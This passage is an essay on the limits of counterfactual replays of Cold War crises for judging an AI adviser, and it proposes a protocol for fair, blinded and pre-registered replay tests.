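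A missile crisis is quite believable even with an AI in the White House. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and improve the balance of missiles, and a better adviser in Washington would have removed neither motive. To prevent the crisis, the AI would have had to warn of the missiles before they arrived, convince Kennedy, and find a response that Kennedy would accept, that Khrushchev would understand and that would make Khrushchev turn back. If each of those five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the AI would have had a 33 per cent chance of preventing the crisis. Lebow uses 50 per cent for each of five steps and gets 3 per cent.

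This arithmetic applies to only one route. As Lebow says, a low probability for one alternative does not mean that history had to turn out as it did, because there may be many other alternatives. The AI might have prevented the crisis in a way nobody has thought of. But anyone who claims it would have has to describe at least one route, and each added step makes that route less probable. Levy therefore prefers counterfactuals that predict only a short way ahead.

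Scholars also disagree about which options an adviser in a replay may suggest. The historian Niall Ferguson would consider only alternatives that people at the time thought of and recorded. This rule protects against hindsight, but it would prevent an adviser from raising anything new, which is one of the main reasons for having one. Levy's approach of asking why the leaders neglected an option seems better. Better advice might well have made a difference if a report had gone astray, but simply reminding leaders of an option would probably have achieved nothing if they thought its drawbacks were too great or that it would ruin them politically.

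### Why listing the ways to war makes it look likelier

Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when some kind of peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically, the answers should be the same, because peace is inevitable only once no violent ending is possible. Yet according to Lebow, the experts thought the outcome had been substantially more open when they answered the question about violence, even though the two questions were almost side by side in the questionnaire.

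In a related experiment, Tetlock and Lebow had experts estimate the probability of several kinds of war separately, such as one confined to the Caribbean and one that spread beyond it. The experts' probabilities for peace and for all these kinds of war added up to well over 100 per cent.

One explanation is that people who hear a broad word like "war" think of only one or two ways it could start. An expert might put the chance of war in October 1962 at 10 per cent. A colleague then asks for the chance of war by each of five routes: a submarine firing its torpedo, an air strike that leads to an invasion, a reprisal for the downed U-2, a clash over Berlin and a false alarm. Few people will answer "zero" to any of these, and few can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 4 per cent one. If the expert gives each route 4 per cent, the total is 20 per cent, double the original estimate, even though the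 expert has learned nothing new.

Either figure could be the more accurate one. The expert may have forgotten some real dangers the first time, or may have exaggerated each of them the second time. The experiments show that the two methods disagree, but not which is right, because the true probability is unknown.

A language model can produce a hundred routes to war in a few minutes, and presenting them to a president could raise his estimate of the danger even if each came with a suitably small probability. An AI adviser that lists ways for a crisis to go wrong should therefore also list ways for it to go right. In 1962 these included a secret trade, a public trade through the United Nations, a Soviet retreat without any trade and a long blockade that both sides got used to. The adviser should then make the probabilities of all the endings add up to 100 per cent, so that it can't raise one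 without lowering another.

Levy reports that thinking through other ways the past could have gone makes people less likely to see the actual outcome as inevitable. This reduces hindsight bias, but taken too far, it can make every crisis look like a narrow escape.

### How little one peaceful ending proves

Suppose there are two advisers. A crisis ends in war 5 per cent of the time if a leader follows the first, and 20 per cent of the time if the leader follows the second. At the start, we are equally likely to have either one. Then a crisis comes, the leader follows the advice, and there is no war.

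The careful adviser had a 95 per cent chance of producing a peaceful ending and the careless one had 80 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. One peaceful ending raises the probability that we have the careful adviser from 50 per cent to 54, and three raise it to 63. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes fourteen in a row, which is more serious nuclear crises than most historians would count in the whole Cold War. One war would shift the odds towards the careless adviser by a factor of four, enough to cancel about eight peaceful endings.

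Even these figures are optimistic, because leaders often ignore advice. If the leader follows the adviser only half the time, and otherwise makes choices that lead to war in 10 per cent of crises, the two risks become 7.5 and 15 per cent. It then takes 28 peaceful endings to reach 10 to 1.

Analysts chose to replay Cuba, 1973 and 1983 because they are famous and well documented, and none of the three ended in nuclear war. In a hundred imaginary Cold Wars with three crises each, the careful adviser would get through all three without nuclear war about 86 times and the careless one about 51 times. Historians in all of those peaceful worlds would see the same record of three crises and no war. Such a record makes it easy to overlook luck. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, argues that planners tend to treat luck as negligible because they can't measure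 it.

An adviser that always recommended restraint would look wise in all three crises. So an adviser might score perfectly on the famous cases only because it always gives the same answer. The choice and labelling of cases can also favour one side of an argument. Lebow and his colleague Janice Gross Stein found that data sets used in deterrence research were biased in which confrontations they included and which they counted as Western successes.

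A replay also cannot show how the opponent would have responded to different advice. The archives record how Khrushchev responded to a quarantine, but not how he would have responded to an air strike or a polite letter. He would also have adjusted to the adviser itself. If he had known that Kennedy relied on a machine that never recommended force, he would have had less reason to withdraw the missiles. The real Khrushchev withdrew them when facing a president who might bomb, so a replay that credits such an adviser with the same peaceful ending assumes he would have done so without that threat.

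Events, too, can return to their old course after one danger is avoided. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, made this point about the 1965 attack on Pleiku, an American base in Vietnam, which is often given as a cause of the American escalation there. "Pleikus are like streetcars," he said, meaning that another would soon come along. The B-59 encounter may also have been one of several that could have started a war. If October 1962 contained ten encounters that each had a 1 per cent chance of starting one, the total risk was 9.6 per cent. Advice that prevented one encounter would have reduced it to 8.6 per cent, while a change in procedure that halved the risk of every encounter would have reduced it to 4.9 per cent.

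### What replays are good for

A defender of replays could accept these criticisms and reply that replays were never meant to prove that an adviser prevents wars. The political scientist Steven Weber, whom Lebow quotes, recommends using counterfactuals as "learning devices" instead of as data. By that standard, the exercises have taught a fair amount that doesn't depend on knowing what would have happened next. They have revealed a question that ExComm failed to pursue, an untested assumption behind the KGB's scores and a single number that could reverse the advice on invading Cuba.

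Anyone who knows about the tactical warheads can think of the question that would have uncovered them. An adviser that asked two hundred questions on 16 October would probably have included that one, but Kennedy would not have had time to read the list. A replay should therefore count the adviser's useless questions as well as the useful one.

Replays also work better on narrow problems. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team of experts how it might have caught him earlier. According to Lebow, they imagined various security procedures and worked out which would have exposed him. They knew a great deal about his personality, his habits and how his Soviet handlers worked. Unlike a government in a missile crisis, Ames also could not respond with state power or nuclear weapons. Which check would have caught him is a much more answerable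 question than how to prevent a missile crisis.

Some of the beliefs behind a piece of advice can be tested even when the advice itself can't. Kennedy thought Khrushchev had sent the missiles because he doubted American resolve, which was a reason to be firm. Lebow, who studied the Soviet evidence with Stein, concludes that Khrushchev overestimated Kennedy's resolve. In Lebow's account, Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he feared that Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba and would have the navy stop the shipments. An adviser that had stated its view of Khrushchev's motives in October 1962 could therefore be graded on that view today, although historians might still dispute the grade.

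Replaying a crisis risks focusing on the wrong causes. The historian Francis Gavin, whose comments Elman and colleagues summarise, warns that counterfactuals draw attention to individuals and accidents because these are easy to imagine changing. A wiser adviser in the Cabinet Room is easier to picture than a world in which neither superpower had put nuclear missiles close to the other's territory, though the absence of those missiles might have done more to prevent the crisis.

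### A protocol for a fair replay

In a fair replay, an archivist who takes no further part would first collect everything that reached the leader's office in a fixed period, such as the week before the decision, including the dull papers. Choosing by date prevents the archivist from picking out the reports that turned out to matter. Each paper needs the date it was written and the date it arrived. The Soviet alert in Poland belongs in a history of 5 November 1983 but not in Perroots's file for that day, because the report reached him in December. Papers he could have obtained by asking go in a second file, which the adviser sees only if it asks. If the adviser is a language model, the researchers also have to deal with leakage.

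Before anyone marks the advice, the adviser records its probabilities, its recommendation and what would change them. Somebody else has already written down the values, including how bad a war would be compared with a humiliating retreat, so that nobody can adjust them later to improve the result. The researchers also publish their marking rules in advance and do not change the instructions afterwards. If a replay goes through several versions, the researchers should report all of them.

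More than one team should run the replay. The six analysts in the CIA's 1969 test disagreed widely about a Soviet attack on China, and a replay by any one of them would have hidden that. The markers also need checking, and the Gurkha experiment offers a way to do it. Three groups mark the same advice on a disguised or little-known crisis. One group is told that the crisis ended peacefully, another is told that it ended in war, and the third isn't told how it ended. If the group told of war gives much lower marks than the group told of peace, the marks depend on the ending at least as much as on the advice.

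The researchers then change one fact at a time and run the adviser again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* is a good model for this. In its invented conflict, every run has the same history up to the tenth round and only the language differs, so any consistent difference in the decision must come from the language. A replay of 16 October could do the same with the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, giving the CIA's low estimate in one version and the true figure in another. The researchers should write down beforehand which way the advice ought to move. They should also make changes that ought to have no effect, such as listing the options in a different order, a test JFK/CBA would have failed.

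Finally, testers should give the adviser quiet crises as well as famous ones, without telling it which is which, so that they can count its false alarms too. The quiet cases could include the earlier Egyptian exercises that ended with the soldiers going home, for 1973, and the NATO exercises of 1980 and 1981, for 1983. Testers would need many such cases, because no false alarms in twenty would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14 per cent. With none in a hundred, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent.
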